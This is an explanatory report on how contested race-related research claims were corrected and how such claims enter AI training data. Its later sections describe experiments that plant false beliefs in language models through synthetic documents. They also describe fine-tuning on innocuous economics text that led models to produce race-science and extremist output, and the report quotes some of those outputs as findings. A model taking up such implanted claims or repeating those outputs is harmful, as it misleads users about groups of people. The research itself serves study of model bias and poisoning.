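A much larger study, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005*, could settle more about stereotype threat. The Accelerator, a network of psychology laboratories, planned to test about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites, using three ways of increasing the threat and three of reducing it. Russell Warne, who has partly defended the national IQ dataset, is also examining the question. Warne and Larsen (2024), in *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans*, set out in advance how they would pool the existing studies and check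 for publication bias.

### What the theory's defenders still hold

Mary Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than twenty years, defended the idea in early 2026 in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that critics confuse the threat, which is an experience, with poor performance, which is only one possible result of it. She says performance should suffer only if people are worried about the stereotype, care about the test and find it challenging. On an easy test, they may even do better because they want to prove the stereotype wrong.

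Murphy accepts that the early samples were too small. She suggests that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened since the 1990s, which would make the effect harder to find. She cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect faded for women but persisted for race. She says the large study of Black students is still in progress.

Some of this is reasonable, since Steele and Aronson defined stereotype threat as a risk of confirming a stereotype, and someone can experience that risk without scoring badly. But if the theory predicts an effect only under certain conditions, the effect should be strongest when those conditions hold, and the evidence on high-stakes tests shows the opposite. In PsyPost's *Largest meta analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*, the researcher Shewach says the effect shrinks substantially in studies that resemble real high-stakes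 testing, where it ranges from negligible to small. Defenders could answer that a real exam already makes everyone anxious, so an extra question about race adds little. That is possible, but it would make the theory very hard to test with exams.

*On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the 2026 replication, asks whether stereotype threat theory can specify in advance when performance should fall. Michael Inzlicht, who used to study stereotype threat, asks in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?* (2026) when the theory stopped being about gaps in test scores and started being about how people feel in uncomfortable rooms.

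Briefs to the Supreme Court have also used this theory. In a comment under Murphy's post, an author of the briefs says that they rested mainly on a 2009 meta-analysis of experiments and school programmes, in which Black students outperformed White students with the same earlier results when the threat was low. The school programmes are a different kind of evidence from a single laboratory test, but a meta-analysis can still inherit publication bias from the studies it combines. The claim about Black students remains contested, while the claim that threat lowers women's mathematics scores in the usual experiments now looks discredited because the large preregistered tests contradict it.

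### Police shootings

In *Officer characteristics and racial disparities in fatal officer-involved shootings*, Johnson and colleagues (2019) asked whether the race of police officers predicts the race of the people they kill. According to The Conversation's *Our database of police officers who shoot citizens reveals who shot citizens*, the team began with news organisations' lists of fatal shootings in 2015 and asked police departments for the race of every officer involved. The resulting database covered 917 shootings from more than 650 departments and took over 1,800 hours to compile.

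Officers' race did not predict the victims' race once the team allowed for the population and crime rates of each county. But the paper also stated that "White officers are not more likely to shoot minority civilians than non-White officers", a sentence quoted in Retraction Watch's *Authors of study on race and police killings ask for its retraction* (2020). The data could not support that conclusion, because every case in the database ended in a fatal shooting. They showed how often a person killed by police was Black, but not how likely a Black person was to be killed in an encounter with police. To compare those risks, researchers also need to know how many people of each race the police encountered:

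Black risk ÷ White risk = (Black deaths ÷ White deaths) × (White encounters ÷ Black encounters)

Suppose police meet 900 White and 100 Black civilians, and kill nine of the White civilians and five of the Black ones. More White people die, but the Black civilians' risk is five times as high, since (5 ÷ 9) × (900 ÷ 100) = 5. The study had data only for the first fraction, the ratio of Black to White deaths. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Claims that policing not racially biased rest on flawed science* gives a similar hypothetical example where the study's approach would wrongly suggest a bias against White people.

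The comparison between officers had the same flaw. If White officers shot both minority and White civilians at twice the rate other officers did, the racial mix of their victims would be the same as that of other officers' victims.

Dean Knox and Jonathan Mummolo, political scientists then both at Princeton, pointed out the problem in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence* (2019). In a later presentation, they showed that without data on encounters, the design is compatible with a racial difference in risk of any size, in either direction. Getting an estimate from it requires assuming that officers encounter equal numbers of minority and White civilians.

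Even when the numbers are good, people disagree about which comparison to make. The 2026 paper *Racial and ethnic disparities in fatal police shootings* reports that Black Americans are about three times as likely as White Americans to be shot dead by police, relative to their share of the population. Cesario and Johnson (2020), in *Statement on the retraction of “Officer characteristics and racial disparities”*, accept that this disparity exists but say it generally disappears when the comparison uses estimates of who commits violent crime. They limit this claim to the 90–95% of fatal shootings in which the person was an immediate threat, and mention some evidence of bias in the rest. The population comparison measures each group's risk of being shot dead, and the crime comparison is meant to test whether officers treat similar situations alike. Crime figures are an imperfect guide to those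 situations, partly because police decide whom to stop.

### How the police paper came to be retracted

Knox and Mummolo posted their criticism in August 2019, within weeks of the paper's publication. According to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2020), PNAS first rejected it. Johnson's team then conceded that their data didn't support the claim about White officers, but said the original findings "largely stand unchanged". Knox and Mummolo appealed, and the journal published their letter in January 2020. By then, they wrote, major news outlets and testimony to Congress had cited the paper's conclusion.

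In April 2020 Johnson and Cesario corrected the sentence to say that as the proportion of White officers in a fatal shooting rose, the person shot "was not more likely to be of a racial minority" (quoted in the Western Journal's *Academics Try To Get Own Study Canned After It Finds Inconvenient Truth*). The new sentence described only people whom police had already shot. In June, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute used the paper in a Wall Street Journal article to argue that systemic police racism is a myth.

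In July the researchers asked PNAS to retract the paper. In their statement, they cited its continued misuse and named Mac Donald's articles. Mac Donald responded in *I Cited Their Study, So They Disavowed It*, warning that politics would drive scholarship if scientists retracted work that challenged orthodoxy. Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020) reports that the researchers then amended their statement and denied that political pressure or dislike of her views had motivated them.

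Mac Donald's complaint has some basis. Cesario and Johnson still considered their data and methods valid for the question they had tested, and scientists don't normally retract a sound paper because someone misquotes it. But the misleading sentence was their own, and they had corrected it before her Wall Street Journal article appeared. Her argument also needed the comparison of risks that their data couldn't provide. The claim about White officers is discredited because the researchers withdrew it. The retraction doesn't settle whether police shootings show racial bias, which is still contested.

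### Why some corrections came faster

| | Black newborns | Stereotype threat and women's mathematics | Police shootings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.8 million birth records | Many small experiments | 917 fatal shootings |
| Main problem | No adjustment for very low birth weight | Publication bias and small samples | No data on encounters without a fatal shooting |
| Time to correction | Four years to the re-analysis | 13 years from the 2005 experiment to the Dutch test, 21 to the multi-laboratory result | About six months to the published criticism, a year to the retraction request |

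The claim popular on the right was corrected fastest, which may simply be because its error was the easiest to find. Anyone who understood probability could find the flaw in the police paper by reading it. Checking the newborn study required access to Florida's hospital records and the file of doctors' races, and testing stereotype threat properly required new experiments on thousands of people. Three cases can't rule out that academics are also quicker to challenge conclusions they dislike. But PNAS at first rejected the criticism of the police paper, which is hard to explain if the journal was eager to discredit a conclusion that conservatives liked. Researchers also still use the national IQ dataset more than twenty years after its publication, although most specialists reject the hereditarian case.

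More cases would not have fixed every problem. The newborn study had about two thousand times as many cases as the police study, but neither had the information needed to support its best-known claim.

### Who passed the corrections on

The police paper became famous mostly through newspaper articles and congressional testimony rather than a citation cascade. It had only 14 citations when the researchers asked for its retraction. The newborn study reached the Supreme Court through a brief. Journals can attach corrections to papers but not to newspaper columns or court opinions.

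Both universities behind the police paper updated their pages. MSUToday's editors removed *The truth behind racial disparities in fatal police shootings* (2019) at the researchers' request and posted a notice explaining why. The University of Maryland kept its page, *Retracted Study*, but put the retraction in the headline. Labelling the page is probably more useful than removing it for someone who has already heard the claim and wants to know what was wrong with it.

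Outlets that disliked a claim often eagerly publicised its correction. National Review, a conservative magazine, reported the failed Dutch test of stereotype threat, and the Washington Examiner used the newborn re-analysis to attack Jackson, suggesting that she was either bad at maths or a liar. Black Health was an exception, telling Black readers about a result that undercut an argument for more Black doctors. A handful of outlets is too few for firm conclusions, but people who read only media that agree with them could easily hear a claim and miss its correction.

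### Differences from race science

None of these three claims is that one race is innately less able than another. In the newborn study and stereotype threat theory, gaps come from circumstances that people can change, while the police paper was about officers' conduct. The claims also differ in how much was wrong. Borjas and VerBruggen reproduced the death rates in the newborn study and disputed only the explanation, and the police database is still a useful record of which officers shot whom. By contrast, critics of the national IQ dataset dispute many of the measurements themselves.

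Greenwood's team helped its critics, and the police researchers requested their own retraction. Some researchers in the other camp have been open too. Becker published the spreadsheet behind the national IQ dataset, and León agreed to the retraction of his paper. Similar openness is harder to find in the case of Pesta, who misled the NIH about his plans for children's genetic data.

The potential harms also differ. A mistaken belief about newborns could make Black parents afraid of White doctors and distract from preventing very low birth weight. Overconfidence in stereotype threat could lead schools to pay for exercises that don't raise scores, and false reassurance about police shootings could delay reforms that would save lives. Race science can harm far more people, because it presents whole populations as less capable by nature. Jensen's pessimism about educational programmes, for example,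 would give governments a reason to stop helping the children who most need better schools.

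## How do these claims enter datasets and language models during training?

A dataset can contain an unstated assumption about race. For years, people learning to build predictive models practised on a table of house prices in 506 census tracts (small neighbourhoods) around Boston. One of its columns, B, describes the share of residents who are Black, but most entries are numbers like 396.9 rather than percentages.

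David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld published the data in 1978 to estimate how much people would pay for cleaner air. They had to allow for other influences on house prices, and they counted race among them. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, an article from a project that makes software for detecting unfairness in models, quotes their reasoning. If White people regarded Black people as undesirable neighbours, prices should fall as the Black share rose from a low level. At very high shares, they thought, discrimination in the housing market would push prices up again. They therefore replaced the share with a curve:

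B = 1000 × (Bk − 0.63)²

Here Bk is the Black share of residents, written as a fraction. B is 396.9 in a tract with no Black residents, falls to zero at 63%, and rises to 136.9 where all residents are Black. A simple linear model multiplies B by a fixed number and adds the result to the predicted price. If that number is positive, the model must predict the lowest prices at 63%, all else being equal, regardless of what buyers in Boston paid. Fairlearn points out that Harrison and Rubinfeld gave no basis for the 63% and no evidence that prices follow such a curve.

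The formula also throws information away. Solving it for the original share gives:

Bk = 0.63 ± √(B ÷ 1000)

A B value of 136.9 could mean that a tract was 26% Black or entirely Black. Only shares below 26% can always be recovered, because the formula's other solution is then above 100%. The column is therefore least informative about the neighbourhoods where Black residents made up the largest share. M. Carlisle investigated the dataset and tried to match the entries to the original census figures but, according to Fairlearn, could not do so for every tract.

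The Boston housing data spread through scikit-learn, a free and widely used machine-learning library. In 2017 a user asked for a replacement in a mailing-list thread titled *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*. One developer answered that recording ethnicity lets people check whether automatic decisions are fair, though he doubted that this was the purpose here. Another participant said that any data about society can reveal discrimination. Both points are reasonable, but B, the variable based on the proportion of Black residents, is a poor tool for checking fairness if it has the same value for 26% and 100%.

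By October 2020, volunteers had removed the Boston housing data from scikit-learn's examples and tests, according to the library's *About the Boston housing prices dataset*. The maintainers then added a warning to the function that loads the data, and removed the function in version 1.2. The warning, in scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, still includes code for downloading the table to study its ethical problems. Some teachers use the table for this purpose, and CMU Statistics' *Boston Housing and fairness assessment* makes it a student project.

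### Predicting crime from faces

Researchers can also create a false group difference by collecting each group's examples differently. In *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained models on ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them convicted criminals. Their best model distinguished the groups with almost 90% accuracy. They reported that the criminals had more curved upper lips and a smaller angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

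The photos of criminals came mostly from the police, while the others came from the web, where people tend to post flattering pictures of themselves. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington noted that a smile widens the mouth and straightens the upper lip, so the model may simply have detected who was smiling. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov noticed that the non-criminals in the sample photos Wu and Zhang printed wore white collars and the criminals did not, which was another clue the model could have used.

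These are confounders, like birth weight in the study of Black newborns. The accuracy figure shows that the two sets of photos differ, but not that the difference is in the men's faces. Even if the model could identify criminals from their faces with 90% accuracy, it would be of little use to the police. If one man in a hundred is a criminal, a model that is right about 90% of each group will flag 9 of the 10 criminals among 1,000 men and 99 of the 990 others, so more than nine in ten of the men it flags will be innocent.

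### What goes into a training corpus

Language models, which learn from text rather than tables of labelled photos, can also pick up false patterns. Developers usually start with copies of billions of public web pages and add books, journal articles, computer code and forum discussions. They then remove menus, adverts, duplicates and pages that a quality filter rates as poor. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the one that actually comes next in the text more likely.

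The training corpora of current commercial models are closed, so nobody outside the companies can count how many pages in them repeat the national IQ dataset. Older and more open corpora give some idea of what developers may collect. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) examined GPT-2's training pages, which OpenAI had gathered by following links posted on Reddit. At least 4,000 of the pages had been shared on r/WhiteRights, a forum that Reddit has banned. In 2023 the Washington Post ranked the roughly 15 million websites in C4, a public corpus that Google built, by how much text each contributed. VDARE, an anti-immigration site associated with white nationalists, ranked 993rd, and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th.

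These counts cover extremist sites of all kinds, not specifically race science. They also don't include the ordinary websites that published versions of Sierra Leone's IQ figure. A developer who blocked every extremist site would still collect those pages.

Quality filters are unlikely to catch these claims either. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to prefer pages that resembled books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested a reconstruction of this filter on American high-school newspapers. The filter favoured newspapers from richer, better educated and more urban areas, and its ratings did not match measures of factual accuracy. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) likewise notes that existing filters target spam and toxicity, not plausible statements that contradict established facts. A calm paper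 with tables and references will probably pass such filters more easily than an angry forum post that correctly explains the paper's errors.

### Why repetition strengthens a claim

The training method itself favours claims that appear often. Suppose many pages contain the phrase "the average IQ in Sierra Leone is", followed by various numbers. Training tries to minimise the model's average loss on the next word:

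average loss = −Σ f(w) × ln p(w)

Here f(w) is the share of those pages in which the number w comes next, and p(w) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when p equals f for every number. If 45 comes next on 90 of 100 pages, a model that fits these pages perfectly will give it a probability of 0.9. Real models also draw on everything else they have learned, so they won't match the shares exactly.

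The formula doesn't account for where the 90 pages got their number, so 90 copies of one table count 90 times. Removing duplicates does little to fix this, because it removes pages with nearly identical wording, and the 174 papers on Sear's list each describe the dataset differently.

Churina and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on small Qwen models. They took 52 facts, such as the atomic number of gold, and wrote true and false versions of each in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other texts. They then continued training the models on these texts while varying the proportion that were false:

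| False share of the training texts | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models were mostly replacing right answers with wrong ones, not becoming less certain. The experiment exaggerates the risk in one way, because the extra training contained only statements about the chosen facts. But it may also understate the risk, because the models had already seen most of these facts many times, whereas few pages give a different figure for Sierra Leone.

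Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a larger model and more realistic documents. They generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated a false claim as true, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. After this training, the model tended to apply the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It also maintained most kinds of false claim when it was given counterarguments generated by another model. The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The model more readily dropped claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity.

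The variety of the documents mattered as well as their number. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with paraphrases of a single text, the model still repeated the claim if asked directly, but was less likely to use it when reasoning about related subjects. A citation cascade produces this kind of variety because the same number appears in economics papers, news articles and quizzes. Larger models absorbed the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

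Slocum and colleagues found little sign that models give less weight to disreputable sources. Attributing the claims to respected institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference. But *Taken out of context* (2023) found that models can learn which source to follow. In that experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and other training examples agreed with one outlet more often than the other. The model learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers.

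The two results are compatible because Slocum's documents all supported the same claim, while the other experiment supplied evidence about which outlet was right. A corpus contains plenty of evidence about which weather forecasts came true but nothing comparable for checking national IQ estimates, so models have less opportunity to learn that *Mankind Quarterly* is a poor source for those estimates.

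### How a number loses its caveat

A number can also reach the model without the information a reader would need to judge it. Journals usually publish a retraction notice on a separate page, and copies of the paper on personal websites stay unchanged. Articles that cited the paper before its retraction still contain the finding. Software that extracts text from a PDF can drop the word "retracted" printed across each page, or separate a table from its footnotes. Developers also cut long documents into pieces for training, so a result and its limitations may end up in different pieces. If the journal retracts the paper after the developers have collected their corpus, the corpus won't include the notice.

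Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied how models learn a number and the story around it. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people over fire offences of all kinds, and had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked them for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

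Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers included the number 183. Others repeated the story with a different number, such as 13 or 133.

They then varied the number and the wording separately. After training on posts with the phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of answers repeated the false story of arson arrests when the posts gave the correct number, 24, and 67% did when the posts gave 183. Posts that gave 183 but described the charges correctly often led to answers with that number, but never to the false story.

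If models treat national IQs the same way, a developer can't check for the problem just by searching answers for 45.07. A model might fail to reproduce that figure but still describe Sierra Leoneans as unintelligent, because so many pages present test scores as a measure of a nation's intelligence. It might also reproduce the figure correctly without mentioning that it is based on 119 people. The bushfire experiment covers one story and one model, so it is unknown how often this happens with other claims.

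Retraining a model on true statements may not fully undo the effects of false ones. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities instead of the true ones, then retrained them on the true ones. The retrained models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But in a game where a program used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards, the program was right 11% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never been trained on the false capitals scored 88% after the same retraining. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, the retrained models still scored 83%.

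### Documents that call a claim false

Debunking a claim requires stating it, and that statement becomes training text too. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether a warning stops a small model from learning what follows it, using insecure computer code rather than factual claims. Without this training, the model wrote insecure code 17% of the time. That rose to 83% after training on insecure code presented as normal, and to 77% after training on insecure code labelled "do not use". The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the warnings gave little or no protection. However, the model reproduced the warning along with the code every time. A chatbot that always repeated the caveat with the claim would be far less misleading than one that repeated only the claim.

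The way a document denies a claim may affect how strongly models learn it. *gabeorosan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment in which a statement that the document was false had little effect. Models learned the claim less strongly if a credible expert rejected it or if the text came from a known fiction author. This makes sense if models learn more from the kinds of correction that appear in ordinary writing, but a short forum post is weak evidence.

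*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes deliberately including false claims as 5–10% of the text for fine-tuning, each marked as false and paired with the correct information. This conflicts less with Enkhbayar's result than it seems to, because a correction, unlike a bare warning, gives the model something true to learn. In the bushfire experiment, corrected posts also led to far fewer false statements than the originals did. An article on Sierra Leone's IQ would probably do more good in a corpus if it explained the 1966 sample than if it only called the figure racist pseudoscience. That is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments tested claims about race.

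### From economics lessons to race and IQ

A developer can fine-tune a language model to make claims about race without including any text about race in the fine-tuning data. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. They had a Claude model answer each question from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were in dry academic prose, didn't mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

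To measure the effects, they asked the models about ten subjects outside the training data, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Another copy of GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). On average, training on right-leaning economics moved the ratings 0.19 to the right, and training on left-leaning economics moved them 0.17 to the left. Neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, showed almost no change. Training on balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1.

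The shift extended to answers about race and IQ. The model trained on right-leaning economics answered a question about Black people by attributing remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. Its answer about Asian people cited adoption studies and described group differences in behaviour as substantially heritable. When asked about Charles Murray, a version trained on the same arguments in a chattier style generated the claim that genes explain about 70–80% of the Black–White IQ gap. Output from the original GPT-4.1 had been dismissive of Murray's research.

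The economics answers contained nothing about adoption studies or race. The model must have learned these arguments in its original training, and fine-tuning made it more likely to use them. Graham and colleagues suggest that it inferred a political identity from the economics and applied it to other subjects, but they don't claim to have established the mechanism. Some of the effect looks like word association, because models trained on right-leaning answers also became more likely to choose right over left, or starboard over port, in questions about physical directions.

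The left-wing results were similar. When prompted for the strongest case for violent revolution, the model trained on left-leaning economics generated an argument that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Training another model on 50 workplace answers that emphasised diversity and inclusion shifted it almost as far left, and its output endorsed disruptive direct action against fascists.

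Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 questions meant to draw out extreme right-wing views, including race science and antisemitism, and 85 for extreme left-wing views, including denial of communist atrocities. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme):

| Fine-tuning data | Right-wing questions | Left-wing questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
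| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Business advice, right-leaning | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Business advice, balanced | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Business advice, left-leaning | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Musical taste, right-coded (such as preferring country music) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Musical taste, left-coded (such as preferring hip-hop) | 0.28 | 0.40 |

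Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics answers tripled its score on right-wing questions, but balanced economics answers produced exactly the same score. The model trained on right-leaning answers also scored slightly higher on left-wing questions than on right-wing ones. Much of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning on economics answers of any kind, perhaps because this weakens the model's earlier safety training. The business data are better evidence of a political effect, since the model scored 0.39 after training on right-leaning advice and 0.22 after training on balanced advice. On left-wing questions, models trained on left-leaning data scored clearly higher than those trained on balanced data in both subjects.

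Many of the questions were leading, and the quoted answers are among the worst examples, so they don't show how the models usually talk. They also don't show how released chatbots answer. The effect doesn't require model-written text, however. When Graham and colleagues used questions and answers published by conservative and libertarian think tanks, mostly on taxes, the share of highly extreme answers rose from 0.4% to 24.7%. With material from progressive think tanks, it rose to 5.1%. The two sets differed in size and subject, so these results don't compare right and left fairly.

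Using GPT-4.1 to judge versions of itself is an obvious weakness. Graham and colleagues had three other models re-rate the answers for political lean, and their ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.98 or higher. That rules out a quirk of one judge, but models trained on similar web pages may all rate an answer as right-wing for the same bad reasons. Graham and colleagues report no comparable check by human raters.

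Some of its tests didn't use a judge. When the models had to choose between two fixed options, the shifts followed much the same pattern. On a separate set of opinion-poll questions, where higher scores are further left, the right-leaning economics moved the model from 0.05 to 0.01 and the left-leaning economics moved it to 0.07. Both changes were in the expected directions but small. The effect was also weaker in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

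As a remedy, Graham and colleagues tried mixing the economics examples with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers. The right-leaning model then differed significantly from the original in only two of the ten subjects, but the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed in all ten. A company that fine-tunes a model to give financial advice would need to test it on subjects like race to see whether such a remedy had worked. Standard tests of ability would not reveal the problem, since the economics models did about as well as the original GPT-4.1 on school mathematics.

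## What do chatbots say when asked directly about group differences?

Kidney medicine is a good place to start testing chatbots on race, because doctors spent two decades using formulas that included a race term and then officially dropped the term. An answer that still includes it is out of date, and anyone can check the answer against the current formula.

### The kidney multiplier

Doctors can't easily measure how well someone's kidneys filter blood, so they estimate the filtration rate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces the race term to an equation published in 1999. Its developers gave Black patients a higher estimate for the same creatinine level, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average and muscle produces creatinine. The CKD-EPI equation, which succeeded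 it in 2009, kept a race term. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, set out its form:

eGFR = μ × min(Scr ÷ σ, 1)^β₁ × max(Scr ÷ σ, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate, Scr is the creatinine level, and the Greek letters are constants. Suppose a White man has an eGFR of 52. For a Black man of the same age and creatinine level, the equation gives 52 × 1.159 = 60.3. An eGFR that stays below 60 is a standard sign of chronic kidney disease, so the White man's doctor would investigate further, while the Black man's doctor might see no reason to.

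In 2021 American kidney specialists adopted a new equation for estimating kidney function (eGFR) that leaves out race. The old one may have delayed Black patients' referrals, treatment and transplants, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*. Figures in AJMC's *Dual biomarker approach best for equitable kidney disease risk assessment* support that concern. If an equation works equally well for everyone, people with the same eGFR should have similar risks of kidney failure. But at an eGFR of 60, Black patients' risk was 2.8 times that of other patients under the race-adjusted equation, compared with 1.3 times under a race-free one. This suggests that many Black patients had worse kidney function than their race-adjusted eGFR indicated.

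Williams (2025) argues in *Comment on “Kidney Function and Incident Stroke and Dementia”* that the old equation fits data on stroke and dementia better than the 2021 equation. Black patients whom the 2021 equation moved below 60 developed dementia at a rate of 11.4 per 1,000 a year, which is closer to the rate for patients above 60 on both equations (5.6) than for those below 60 on both (23.3). But these patients were all near the threshold, so one would expect them to be healthier than people far below it.

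A better reason for caution is that deleting the race term made the estimates for Black patients too low, as POCN's *Race-Free eGFR Equations With Creatinine and Cystatin C Improve CKD Accuracy* reports. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gave more accurate results without asking anyone's race. The multiplier is therefore discredited as a rule for treating patients, even though the groups' average creatinine levels did differ in the data.

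### Nine questions in 2023

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two doctors checked all 45 answers from each model for debunked ideas about race, and a third settled disagreements.

Every model failed on some questions. Both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race to calculate eGFR, a measure of kidney function, and justified it with claims about Black people's muscle mass, even when the question didn't mention race. Models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black patient. One GPT-4 answer put normal lung values for Black people 10–15% lower than for White people. All four models described racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist.

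The models did much better on the most inflammatory questions. All of them rejected the idea that White people have larger brains than Black people, and almost all gave good answers about the genetic basis of race. Omiye and colleagues suggest that developers may have used human feedback to correct answers on subjects known for misinformation. This is plausible, since a company worried about scandal would probably check answers about brain size before answers about kidney function. The old kidney equations had also been in medical texts for two decades, so they probably appeared many times in the training data.

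Adam Rodman, a doctor and medical historian, welcomed the study but criticised its design. Burke and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Bombshell Stanford study finds ChatGPT and Google’s Bard answer medical questions* that he said "no one in their right mind" in medicine would ask a chatbot to calculate kidney function. He had a point about doctors, who have calculators for this, but patients ask chatbots too. Roxana Daneshjou, who co-wrote the study, said some of her patients had already used them to look for a diagnosis. Omiye and colleagues compared their approach to red teaming, a deliberate search for bad answers in which a single failure counts. That is a sensible way to find faults, but it can't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

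The study also had no human comparison. Deb and Rodman (2024) later supplied one in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, giving GPT-4 and Gemini Pro a questionnaire that 222 medical students and junior doctors had already answered. It included 11 false statements about biological differences between races. The trainees also made such errors, rating 12% of the false statements as at least possibly true, compared with 24% for Gemini Pro and 9% for GPT-4.

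Han and colleagues tested three models on the kidney equation without asking for the equation itself. They described 20,000 invented patients to each model, requested an eGFR for each patient, and fitted the equation above to the answers. GPT-4's estimates implied a multiplier of 1.153 for Black patients, almost exactly the abandoned figure. The multiplier was 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These multipliers would change the man's eGFR of 52 to about 60.0, 63.8 and 52.4, respectively. The method can detect a race adjustment that is never stated in a model's answers. The paper appeared in 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

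### Newer models

Tests of more recent models mostly examine whether a patient's race changes a medical decision. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, descriptions of patients in pain that differed only in race and sex. The descriptions either stated the patient's race or hinted at it with a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The choice of model mattered far more. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model. The evidence is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings, because the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

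*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy when it worked from text, and four small ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined. With 108 comparisons at the usual significance threshold, about five would be expected by chance, so these four are hardly evidence of bias. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) found no significant effects of race on diagnoses from GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, but found eight for Grok 3.

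The results were less reassuring in a dental study, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, where stating a patient's race changed the recommendations that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini made from X-rays. The direction of the change depended on the model. For example, Claude gave Black patients worse prognoses, while GPT-5.4's prognoses showed no effect. This looks more like separate quirks than one false claim that all the models learned from medical texts.

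Newer models are no better than older ones at representing racial groups accurately when they invent patients. For *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 fictional cases with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that work through a problem before answering. o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group by more than 20% for 78% of the medical conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 for 89%. The figure for the older GPT-4 was 67%, according to Flinders University's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*. Both newer models overrepresented Black patients in cases of diseases such as lupus.

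The university's release also offers a more benign explanation, which is that the models write typical cases rather than representative ones. If 60% of people with a disease belong to one group, a model that always describes the most typical patient will place every patient in that group, even if it has learned the correct share. Medical students who practise on such cases could still get a false impression of who gets the disease.

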